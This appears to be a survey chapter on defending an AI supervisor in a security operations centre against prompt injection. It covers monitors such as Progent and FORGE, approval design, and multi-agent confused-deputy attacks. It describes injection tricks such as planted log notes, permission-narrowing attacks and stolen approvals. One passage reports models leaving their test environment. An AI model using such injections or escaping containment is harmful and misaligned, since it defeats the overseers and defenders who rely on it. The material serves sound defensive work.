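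| Isolate the server | Evidence that an analyst has endorsed | Try to deceive the analyst |
| Close the alert | A match with the calendar of authorised scans on address, server and time | Attack from the scanner's own machine during a scan, if he controls it |

Endorsement is an exception in most software, but nearly all of a SOC's work consists of tasks that must act on untrusted content, because the evidence about an attack mostly comes from the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues describe such tasks as the deepest open problem for these defences, and note that nobody has a principled account of which ones can be secured. The labels ensure that untrusted data reach the firewall only through an endorsement rule, so an attacker who can satisfy that rule doesn't need to defeat the labels.

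The endorsement rules therefore belong in the trusted base, and the security team should review them as carefully as the firewall configuration. Each rule should cover one purpose, so that an address endorsed for searching remains untrusted for blocking. Endorsements should also expire with the case. Otherwise, the supervisor may store an endorsed claim in memory and rely on it months later.

The rule for closing alerts has the largest drawback. Many harmless alerts match no authorised scan or other trusted record, and the only evidence that they are harmless is text the visitor wrote. Under a strict rule, those alerts stay open until an analyst looks at them. A SOC that wants the supervisor to close them has to rely on the model's judgement.

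## Checking every action against a policy outside the model

A reference monitor at the tool boundary can enforce the endorsement rules for the web-server supervisor. The supervisor proposes a call, such as blocking an address, but holds no credentials for the firewall. The monitor is ordinary code that compares the tool, the arguments and the context with a written policy, then passes the call on or refuses it. The context can include the original alert, earlier calls in the case, and records such as the partner list. The monitor does not use the supervisor's reasons for the call, so an attacker gains nothing by making them persuasive.

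### A policy for two actions

A short policy for isolating a host and closing an alert might look like this:

```
refuse every call that no rule allows

allow isolate_host(host)
  when host == alert.server
  and  approvals contains (case.id, "isolate", host)

allow close_alert(id)
  when id == alert.id
  and  scan_calendar covers (alert.address, alert.server, alert.time)
```

The SIEM or the server fills in every `alert` field used here, and the supervisor cannot write to the approvals list or the calendar.

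Suppose an analyst has reviewed the evidence and approved isolating web-03. The supervisor proposes `isolate_host("web-03")`. The monitor confirms that the alert names web-03, finds the approval for this case, and makes the call with a credential that only the monitor holds. If the supervisor had named the database server instead, the monitor would have rejected the proposal.

In another case, the browser name contains a note saying that the security team authorised the scan. The supervisor accepts the note and proposes `close_alert(4712)`. The alert number is correct, so the monitor then searches the calendar for a scan of web-03 from 203.0.113.9 at 02:14. It finds none, so it refuses the call, leaves the alert open and returns a message naming the condition that failed.

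Only the calendar condition stops this call, because an honest closure of alert 4712 would look identical.

### Progent

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), policies are rules that allow or forbid a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions. A condition can compare values, test whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. Forbid rules take effect before allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. After a block, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message so the agent can try something else.

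Writing a policy by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and can propose changes after each tool call. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes allowing the agent to read emails and post messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

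Progent checks each proposed policy change with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. Let A(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. If A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*), the new policy *P*′ is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. Restricting the Slack posts is a narrowing, while adding the Slack tool or a tool to forward the inbox is an expansion. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement: the set of permitted calls cannot grow without approval.

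With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 1.0%, compared with 39.9% for the undefended agent. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of agent tasks with injections, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Utility stayed about the same on both. In these experiments, every policy expansion was approved automatically, to represent a careless user. This is a demanding test of the policy writer, but monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the results, because every update took effect whatever the solver found. The results therefore measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies while reading injected text.

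On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, with no updates, cut the attack success rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before it had read anything hostile. Denying every expansion was slightly safer than approving them all. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

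Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the tools the task needed. Hand-written rules stopped all of these attacks. Shi and colleagues also tried injections aimed at the policy writer, such as a reminder to permit the tools the attack required, but these raised the success rate only marginally. Narisetty and colleagues independently retested the defence on a small open model and found that it remained effective.

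A SOC cannot adopt this design unchanged, because Progent assumes that the user's request is benign. A supervisor's request is an alert, and outsiders can write text into some of its fields. The policy writer, like the planner in a fixed plan, should therefore see only the fields that an outsider cannot fill with text.

Automatic narrowing is a subtler problem because an attacker may want the supervisor to lose permissions. Shi and colleagues treat narrowing as safe because it only removes permissions. An attacker could plant a log line that leads the policy model to treat blocking or further searches as no longer necessary for a case. The solver would confirm that the change is a narrowing, and the supervisor would lose those tools without anyone's approval, though restoring them would require it. Progent's experiments measured whether attackers could trigger harmful calls, so they don't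 show whether this attack would work.

One remedy is a generic policy, a fixed rule that an organisation writes for all tasks. Progent applies generic policies first, and a task policy cannot override their explicit decisions. For example, if a generic policy allows log searches, a task policy cannot block them.

Adding a task policy can permit calls that the generic policy alone would not, although Shi and colleagues state that it cannot. If no generic rule covers a call, their algorithm passes the decision to the task policy, which may allow it. To protect the payment provider, the SOC therefore needs a generic rule that explicitly forbids blocking partners.

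### Conseca

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that hand-written policies cannot cover the range of settings in which general-purpose agents act. For example, whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email contains, why the user wants it gone, and whether the account is for work or private use. Fixed rules and confirmation prompts were adequate for software that did a few things in a few settings. Their framework, Conseca, generates a policy for each task just before it is needed, in a form that a person can check.

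According to Narisetty and colleagues, Conseca generates the policy from trusted context and enforces it deterministically. A hostile log line therefore cannot change the policy, whereas it might change Progent's through that system's policy updates. In a SOC, Conseca might let the model run searches and open a ticket in response to a web scan, and also let it isolate machines in response to a ransomware alert.

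Narisetty and colleagues list adversarial planning as a remaining risk. A misled supervisor could combine calls that the policy permits individually. For example, it might run a permitted search of internal records for customer names, then put a name into a permitted query to an outside service. A policy that checks each call separately would miss the leak.

### FORGE

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address this with FORGE, whose rules can refer to everything that may have influenced a call. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with a link from each event to the later events that may depend on it. The policy is written in Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. One rule stops the leak:

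```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

One FORGE rule denies an action if it sends data outside, may have been influenced by untrusted input, and may carry a secret. Other rules pass the untrusted and secret labels from each event to the events that depend on it, through any number of steps. If one rule allows a call and another denies it, FORGE denies it. The rules are written in Datalog, which always reaches a definite answer on a finite set of facts. In a test with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

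Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. All four rows below also repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| No further defence | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with FIDES's rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with rules for individual arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

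The rules in the last row check whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. They therefore allow an agent to act after reading untrusted text, while FIDES's rules usually prevent this. The comparison probably understates how well FIDES performs, because it used AgentDojo's standard agent instead of the FIDES planner, which hides untrusted text in variables to preserve utility.

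AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocks the harmful call. Without those attacks, the rate in the last row is 0.2%. The remaining successes affected only the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check and which, in a SOC, is the report the analyst reads.

FORGE guarantees that a call the policy denies never runs. This holds if every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate and complete. The first condition fails if a tool's code opens a network connection by a route that FORGE doesn't cover. The second fails if the graph lacks a link, because the rules then can't account for the influence it would have recorded. An extra link only causes unnecessary refusals.

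Datalog also has no built-in notion of time, so a SOC that wants to limit the supervisor to five blocks an hour has to track timestamps itself.

### Who writes the policy

| System | Who writes the rules | Check on the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model for each task, and people for the generic rules | A solver finds expansions, and an approver accepts or refuses them |
| Conseca | A model for each task | A person can read the policy |
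| FORGE | People, or a model that translates their instructions | Review before deployment |

All three systems enforce their rules with ordinary code, so a wrong rule produces the same mistake every time. Palumbo and colleagues point out that nothing formally guarantees that Conseca's generated policies match the user's intent. They say the same of their own translator, which may omit a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule nobody asked for. Their remedy is to check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. Software can also search the Datalog rules for contradictions before they are deployed.

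*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people can easily make errors when writing them by hand. It also warns that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. Progent's solver helps with this only if the approver refuses bad expansions of what the policy allows.

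Tsai and Bagdasarian's argument about scale is much weaker for a SOC than for a personal assistant. Only a few of the supervisor's tools change anything, and the security team can write and review rules for those, perhaps from a model's draft. If a model writes rules while the supervisor is working, the designer should count that model as part of the trusted base for every permission it can grant and every defensive permission it can remove.

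### PocketAgents

Progent, Conseca and FORGE come from work on general-purpose agents. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) applies similar checks to network defence. Its model has no response tools. The model investigates and returns a typed report, whose named fields must contain particular kinds of values. Ordinary code then determines whether the report leads to an action.

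Three files define each agent. The manifest lists the alerts that start the agent, the actions it may request, the fields its report must contain, and limits on its searches. The prompt explains how to investigate. The context file holds local facts, such as which services legitimately send data to certain ports. When an alert arrives, a program called the dispatcher loads the matching agent and gives it read-only access to activity records. The design sets three conditions for accepting the agent's final report:

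- the report is readable and contains the required fields, with values of the right type
- the requested action is on the manifest's list
- the target appears in the records that the agent's searches returned

A yes-or-no field states whether the agent has confirmed an attack. A report that answers "no" is valid and leads to no action.

Barbieri and colleagues tested two agents in a simulated company network, using an attack modelled on DarkSide, the ransomware campaign that hit Colonial Pipeline. The attacker scanned the network, moved between machines, contacted a control server and copied files out. One agent looked for contact with the control server, and the other for the copying. The only action either could request was a network block. The researchers attempted 36 runs with six models, but providers rejected the requests for three of the models, which left 18 trials.

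| Model | Valid block | Rejected report | Decision not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 13 | 4 | 1 |

The 13 valid blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt. They confined the attacker to the first machine, and no files left the network. In each of the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files.

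All four rejected reports came from the agent that looked for copied files, which had to weigh more evidence. GPT-4o-mini wrote its analysis as prose and never produced a report. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight reports during its investigation but included none in its final answer. The dispatcher ignores intermediate reports because the model may later change its conclusion. Current models may well follow the format more reliably than these old ones, as GPT-5.2 did in its six trials.

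Every block hit the attacker's control server, but the system did not enforce the condition on targets during the trials. Barbieri and colleagues checked it afterwards by comparing the targets with the search results. Enforcing the condition would catch an address that the model had invented. The rule also has to tie the target to the alert to protect the payment provider, as the endorsement rule for blocking does.

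One trial shows why a policy should control arguments precisely. The same outside machine received harmless monitoring data on port 9200 and the attacker's traffic on port 8888 (a port number identifies a service on a machine). The agent's block specified both the address and the port, so it stopped only the attacker's traffic. A tool that accepted only an address would have blocked the monitoring data too.

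Barbieri and colleagues did not include prompt injection in their trials, but they argue that a misled agent could still request only what its manifest allows. This argument is strong for harmful actions but weak for suppression, because a report that no attack is confirmed is always valid. They also ran no trials without an attack, so the results cannot show how often the agents would block legitimate traffic.

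### When a refusal leaves the attack running

Security engineers usually design systems to refuse when in doubt. An email assistant that fails to send a message does little harm. But in the four trials with rejected reports, the checks worked as intended and the attacker still took the files, so suppressing the alert would have gained him nothing more.

The two kinds of error have different costs for each action:

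| Action | Cost of a wrong approval | Cost of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | The attack disappears from the queue | An analyst reads one more alert |
| Search internal logs | A wasted search | The investigation stalls |
| Block an address for one hour | Customers may lose access | The attacker continues |
| Isolate the server | The website goes down | The intruder may reach other machines |

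Refusing is the better default for closing alerts, and allowing is better for searches. Neither default is safe for blocking and isolation, so the designer has to decide what happens after a refusal.

The monitor can explain the refusal and let the agent try again. This worked in one of FORGE's tests, where agents needed approval before they could query a drug database. FORGE reduced the number of unauthorised queries in 15 trials from 40 to zero. The agents still reached the correct answer in every trial, because they obtained approval after a refusal and repeated the query. The mean time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. Another attempt might well have allowed the Claude 3.5 Haiku trial to succeed. It seems less likely to help GPT-4o-mini, which failed all three trials of the file-copying agent, so the system should probably give the second attempt to a different model.

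Software can also force a model's output into the required format. That would prevent most malformed reports, though the model could still put wrong information in the fields.

If the retry fails, the system can take a modest action that requires no judgement from a model, such as blocking the address in the alert for an hour unless it belongs to a partner. An attacker may be able to trigger this fallback, for instance by filling the logs with so much text that the agent reaches its search limit. The fallback must therefore be acceptable even if an attacker can trigger it at will. A short block may meet this standard, but isolating the web server does not, because any visitor could then take the website down by confusing the agent.

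Failed cases should also go to an analyst as urgent. In the simulation, the analyst would have had little time to act, because the three failed GPT-4o-mini runs with the file-copying agent took an average of about 224 seconds to go from the start of the scenario to full compromise.

### Filtering logs and asking the model to check itself

Gazani and colleagues apply most of their defences before the model chooses a response. Fixed rules in Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, shorten overlong text and replace known injection phrases with harmless markers. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks around language models, then prompts the model to check whether the alert contains an attempt to manipulate it. If the model finds none, it chooses between blocking an address, deleting a file, killing a process and doing nothing. Finally, the model checks whether its own answer is acceptable.

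Gazani and colleagues tested the design with 20 injections in synthetic Wazuh alerts, using Gemma 3 12B on a local machine. The fixed rules caught 3 of the 20. The model's self-check caught 18, and one of the two it missed overrode the model's instructions. Gazani and colleagues describe the alerts that reach the self-check as trusted, although 17 injections had passed the fixed rules. They report no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many harmless alerts the self-check would block.

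| Check | Performed by | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten overlong text | Code | Guaranteed |
| Replace listed phrases | Code | Guaranteed for text that matches the patterns |
| Detect injections in the alert | Model | Statistical: 18 of 20 |
| Confirm that the answer has the right format and an approved action | Model | Statistical, with no separate result |

With 20 attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. If the model misses one injection in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries twenty times has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it.

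The check on the answer is in the wrong place and should be done in code outside the model. A few lines can confirm that an action is on a list of four, as the PocketAgents dispatcher does, and an injection cannot make the code skip that comparison. But this check would not restrict the action's target. The model could name the payment provider's address or an important file, and the action would still pass. Doing nothing would also pass, because it is one of the four actions.

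The design handles refusals better than PocketAgents does. When a self-check blocks an alert or an answer, the system records the attempt and Wazuh raises a high-severity alert that shows the source address, so a failed injection draws attention to the attacker. A monitor could treat its own refusals the same way. For example, if the supervisor tries to close alert 4712 and the calendar contains no matching scan, the refusal suggests that something in the logs may have misled the supervisor, and an analyst should look at that alert first.

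## Deciding which actions need human approval

Most of these designs refer some decisions to a person. Progent does this for policy expansions, RTBAS for calls that fail a check, and Prudentia for untrusted data that needs endorsement. When a decision depends on what untrusted evidence means, a person has to make it. No fixed rule can determine from the web server's logs whether an unfamiliar upload justifies taking the website down. An analyst can phone the server's administrator, who may know that a colleague uploaded the file an hour ago, and an attacker who controls only the logs can't influence that call.

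The analyst becomes part of the trusted base for every action that needs approval. Analysts have little attention to spare, so the designer has to choose which actions they review.

### Sorting the supervisor's actions

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an attacker could persuade a supervising model that a particular block needs no approval.

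Likelihood is a poor guide when someone is trying to cause the mistake. A supervisor might run for a year without blocking the payment provider, then block it on the first day an attacker tries. The cost of delay is more useful in a SOC:

| Action | Undoing a mistake | Who it affects | Cost of an hour's delay | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket | Close the ticket | One analyst | Small for most alerts | No approval |
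| Block an address for one hour | The block expires | Everyone who shares the address | The attacker continues | Approval in advance, within limits |
| Isolate the server | Reconnect it, but lost sales stay lost | Every visitor to the website | The intruder may reach other machines | Approval of each call |
| Close the alert | Reopen it, if anyone notices | Anyone the hidden attack harms | Almost none | A matching trusted record, or approval |

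The risk of closing an alert is easy to underestimate because reopening one takes a single click. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a practitioner's cheat sheet, sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and defines writing as a change that the AI can undo on its own. Closing an alert fits that definition, but a wrongly closed alert stays closed unless someone notices the mistake. Delaying a closure also does little harm, so closing has a stronger case for approval than blocking does.

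The cheat sheet also advises justifying more autonomy by making actions recoverable, for example disabling unused firewall rules instead of deleting them. A block that expires after an hour follows the same principle.

High-impact actions should need human approval however confident the supervisor is. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance to this effect by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute. Under their guidance, low-impact actions can run unattended if the confidence score is high. A prompt injection that misleads the supervisor may also raise its confidence score, so the score would give little protection to a SOC that classed closing an alert as low-impact.

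### Approving a tool or an exact call

When an analyst approves blocking 203.0.113.9, the software might record permission to use the blocking tool once, or permission to block that address. Dongol shows why the difference matters with two versions of an assistant that reads emails and sends replies that its user, Alice, approves.

In the first version, Tool Approval, each approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. The attack takes four steps:

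1. The assistant reads an email containing an instruction to send the attacker some private data from its memory.
2. Alice approves her reply to the email.
3. Before the assistant sends that reply, the model obeys the instruction and sends the private data. The monitor allows this because it has an unused approval.
4. The assistant tries to send Alice's reply, and the monitor refuses because the approval has gone.

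Dongol's proofs cover only leaks, but an injected call can use up an approval on a harmful action in the same way. In a SOC, for example, an analyst might approve a block on the attacker's address, and an injected call might use that approval to block the payment provider instead. The monitor would then refuse the block on the attacker because the approval had already been used.

In the second version, Call Approval, Alice approves the exact contents of the message. The injected call now succeeds only if the private data matches her reply. The attacker receives the same single message either way, but it arrives one step early if the two match, so an attacker who can time the message learns whether they do. Dongol judges an agent secure if injections reveal only what the task could have revealed without them. By that standard, Call Approval is secure against an attacker who sees only the contents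 and order of messages, but not against one who also sees their timing.

A SOC's secret list of watched addresses could leak in a similar way. Suppose an analyst approves a block on the attacker's address, and an injected instruction tells the supervisor to block the first address on the list. If the two addresses match, the block takes effect slightly early. This reveals one yes-or-no answer per approval. An outsider who doesn't know when the analyst approved the block would struggle to measure the difference. For most SOCs, this leak matters much less than an approval that an attacker can use for another address.

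The monitor could avoid both problems by making the call itself as soon as the analyst approves it. The supervisor would not need to request the call again, so there would be no unused approval that an injected call could use.

An approval should cover every argument that changes the action's effect, including a block's duration and port. It should also work only once and expire when the case closes. Otherwise, after analysts reconnect web-03, a later injection could isolate it again under the old approval.

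### Measuring how often an agent needs approval

Kolluri and colleagues define autonomy as the fraction of consequential actions an agent can execute without human approval while preserving security. Their experiments measure two related quantities. If *v*ᵢ is the number of calls in task *i* that fail the policy check and so need a person, then:

- human-in-the-loop load = the sum of *v*ᵢ over all completed tasks
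- TCR@*k* = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*

TCR@0, where TCR stands for task completion rate, is the share of tasks the agent completes without asking anyone. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the drawbacks of defences because they compared a defended agent that could not ask for help with an undefended one that could act freely. Real products often ask for approval. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only calls by itself and asks the user to approve the others.

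The agent Prudentia requests endorsements and also takes the policy into account when planning. It gives the model the label on the model's own context and the policy for each tool. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to justify doing so and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can skip the endorsement if no consequential call will follow.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs without attacks. Prudentia's load follows from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

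| Agent | Human-in-the-loop load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With this model, most of the reduction in approval requests came from tracking labels and hiding untrusted text, both of which FIDES already does. Prudentia's extra planning helped more with o4-mini, where it cut requests by nearly half compared with FIDES.

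The second benchmark, WASP, tests browsing agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites in 84 cases. Across four models, injections diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of Reddit cases. The ordinary agent averaged 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model.

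The WASP tasks only require the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, so Prudentia never has to read what other people wrote. For a SOC supervisor, nearly all its work is reading such text, so the AgentDojo tasks that depend on untrusted content are a closer comparison. On those tasks, Prudentia reduced the human approval load by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with FIDES.

A low approval load is good only if the policy is sound, because a rule that let the supervisor close any alert would also eliminate approvals for closing alerts. Kolluri and colleagues also acknowledge that these checks can replace approval only as a defence against attacks, since they don't catch a model's own misunderstandings. In Canale's simulation, such mistakes left many attacks with no open alert even though nobody had injected anything.

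### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and cite older studies of it. ASD's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists oversight fatigue and overreliance on AI among the risks for security teams.

Closing alerts would create the most approval requests. If a supervisor proposed closing 8,000 alerts a day and an analyst spent 30 seconds on each, the reviews would take about 67 hours a day, full-time work for more than eight analysts. An attacker can also add to the queue by sending noisy scans from many rented machines, then hide the request that matters among the others.

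The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. If hundreds of alerts match the same trusted record, an analyst can approve one rule for all of them. The cheat sheet advises setting aside time for reviews and having someone recheck a sample of approvals. Rechecking a random 5% has a 5% chance of catching any particular mistake, so it is better for estimating the error rate than for stopping an attack. The SOC could also insert occasional test requests that analysts should refuse, and count how many they approve.

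### What the approver sees

An analyst who reads only the supervisor's summary may approve what the attacker wants, because injected log text can distort the summary. Kolluri and colleagues suggest also showing the analyst the data's origin and its trust and secrecy labels, none of which an attacker can alter. They leave the design of this display to future work, so there is no evidence yet on how much it would help.

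For a request to isolate web-03, an ordinary program could build the screen from these parts:

- the exact call, and the services that depend on the server
- the fields that the SIEM and the server recorded
- the raw log lines that triggered the alert, with the visitor's text marked as untrusted
- the supervisor's recommendation, placed last and marked as a model's output

A fixed rule should select the log lines the analyst sees, because a misled supervisor could leave out the ones that matter. The analyst should also be able to search for more. Raw evidence can still mislead people. The attacker wrote the browser name, and a cover story about approved maintenance might persuade a tired analyst as easily as a model. Because of the label, the analyst knows to check the story with someone else, which takes time.

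### Attacks that move faster than review

Some attacks finish before anyone can review them. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) describes attackers using agent systems that can go from a first foothold to data theft in minutes. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, says in the article that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

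Much of that hour goes on organisational questions, such as who may interrupt sales. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes a similar point in *One does not simply defend agentically*, quoting a maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An organisation can settle many of these questions before an attack. For example, the security team might pre-authorise up to five one-hour blocks an hour, provided each satisfies the endorsement rule, and an analyst would review each block after it took effect.

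Pre-authorisation suits isolation less well, but the team can approve a smaller step in advance. The firewall could stop web-03 from opening new connections to internal machines other than its database. The website would stay up while an analyst considered full isolation, and an intruder would find it harder to spread. If nobody answered the isolation request within ten minutes, it would go to a second named approver and the smaller restriction would stay in place.

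Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent without waiting for a person when it crosses a threshold. In a SOC, an attacker might trip the breaker to switch off the defenders' agent, so the breaker should also alert an analyst and leave existing blocks in place.

Roth recommends reducing what attackers can reach by removing unneeded services and credentials. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC expects agentic defence programmes to become the best answer to automated attacks in time, but wants organisations to put basic security first while those programmes mature.

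### Official guidance in 2026

Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) dates *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* to 1 May and calls it the first guidance from the Five Eyes countries specifically on agentic AI. In that guidance, ASD and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of this advice would rule out a supervisor that can block addresses, and perhaps one that reads internal logs.

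Their examples of actions that need human approval include system resets, network egress (sending data out of the network) and deletion of critical records. If egress includes every threat-intelligence lookup, an analyst would receive an approval request for almost every alert. A standing approval for lookups that contain only a connecting address would be more practical. They also suggest requiring several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions, and a person as well when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents adds little protection if all the agents have read the same hostile log.

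They also recommend holding requests to delete logs or audit records until a person approves them. Closing an alert hides evidence from analysts in much the same way, so a SOC could reasonably require approval for that too.

ASD's paper on cyber defence, published the same month, allows more automation. ASD advises human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and limits autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. A one-hour block meets both descriptions, so the two rules are consistent only if approval in advance counts as human approval. ASD seems to intend this, because the paper also suggests that AI could run several response plans in parallel at machine speed while people oversee high-impact decisions.

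The paper's SOC example is less convincing. In it, an organisation gradually comes to trust its platform to suppress false positives, but a good record on ordinary alerts is weak evidence of how the platform will handle alerts that contain an attacker's text. ASD does separately recommend safeguards against prompt injection when AI systems read logs, and testing that includes malicious activity.

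Later statements also encouraged the use of AI in defence while advising caution. On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) urged leaders to use AI deliberately to strengthen defence. On 24 July, after OpenAI's models had left their test environment and accessed Hugging Face's systems, ASD (2026) called for approval points for higher-risk activities. It also said that people should be able to review actions and, where necessary, reverse them. It recommended increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature.

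The NCSC has also outlined a way to estimate the risk of defensive actions and automate the lowest-risk ones first. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, these are often tasks that advise a person without changing a system. Chismon says researchers still need to find out how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. One of his examples is using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. The one-hour block depends on the same knowledge, because a partner list protects only partners whose addresses someone has recorded.

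## Securing a supervisor that directs several agents

A SOC can divide the supervisor's work among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. For the web-server alert, a log agent searches the server's logs. An endpoint agent queries the security program on web-03 for running processes and changed files. A response agent applies blocks and isolations. The supervisor gives each agent a task, reads its report and chooses the next step, so it may never see a raw log line.

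This division makes least privilege easier to apply. The log agent reads the most hostile text and needs only search rights, while the response agent holds the firewall credential and never has to read a log. However, the supervisor connects the two. If an attacker's text in the logs changes what the log agent reports, and the supervisor passes that report to the response agent, the attacker has influenced the firewall without any agent exceeding its permissions.

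### Central and peer-to-peer arrangements

In a central arrangement, every message passes through the supervisor. Agents in a peer-to-peer arrangement message each other directly, so the log agent could send a block request to the response agent. Ten agents that may all message each other have 45 links to guard, compared with nine links for a supervisor with nine subordinates.

The supervisor is the natural place to label messages, check requests and keep a record. It is also a single point of failure, because an attacker who controls it can direct every agent, and an investigation stops if the supervisor stops. In *AgenticCyOps*, Mitra, Patel and colleagues (2026) chose a central arrangement for a security operations centre and acknowledge this drawback. Barbieri and colleagues also propose a coordinator for their PocketAgents but have not tested one.

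The designer can reduce the risk by placing the reference monitor in the software that carries the messages, outside the supervising model. If the supervisor crashes, the software can keep existing blocks in place and pass open cases to analysts.

The arrangement also affects label creep. If all the agents share one conversation, a single hostile log line makes every agent's context untrusted. If each agent has its own context, the line affects only the agent that reads the logs, until another agent reads its report. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) identifies better isolation and declassification as the two ways to reduce label creep. It models tasks and arrangements of agents as graphs, so a designer can compare arrangements without running a language model.

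### Acting on another agent's report

A simulated exercise provides some evidence that a model will take defensive action because another agent reports a compromise. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, put language models into CAGE 4, a simulated network in which five defending agents protect different zones from an intruder. Each defender sees only its own part of the network and can send the others eight bits per step. Castro and colleagues gave the bits fixed meanings:

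- five bits identify the agents whose zones seem to be the source of malicious activity
- two bits give the level of compromise in the sender's own zone, from none to administrator access
- one bit shows whether the sender is busy

In the most closely examined run, OpenAI's o3-mini controlled one defender, and agents trained by reinforcement learning controlled the other four. The model's stated reasons show that it removed suspicious processes and blocked traffic between zones when other agents signalled a possible compromise. It preferred milder actions, such as deploying a decoy, when they signalled only a user-level compromise. It also misread messages several times, for example by attributing agent 3's message to agent 4.

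The exercise cannot show how often a false signal would cause a wrong block, because no attacker tampered with the messages and the analysis of reasons covers one run of 500 steps. It does show that a message can be dangerous without containing an instruction. An eight-bit message is too short to hold a sentence, but an attacker who could make one agent signal administrator access might get another agent to cut off a zone.

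The models did not defend the network especially well either. A team of GPT-4o-mini agents averaged −2,547, against −493 for a team of trained agents (closer to zero is better). However, the models are old, the other team had trained in the simulator, and the scale penalises lost service more directly than it penalises an intruder's access.

### Hijacking a supervisor through its agents

Attackers can cause such false reports. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, placed hostile content in files and web pages that a subordinate agent would open. The agent reported the content as a real problem with its task, and the orchestrator had another agent carry out the supposed remedy. Computer scientists call the misled agent a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate position on behalf of someone who has none.

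The attacks targeted five set-ups built on three open-source frameworks, using OpenAI and Google models from 2024. Average success rates ranged from 45% to 64%, whereas older injection texts almost never worked on the same systems. In some runs, an agent recognised the attacker's code as harmful, but the system still ran it.

Removing the central orchestrator did not help. When agents took turns in a fixed order, the main attack succeeded between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The rates for two central orchestrators in the same framework ranged from 33% to 98%.

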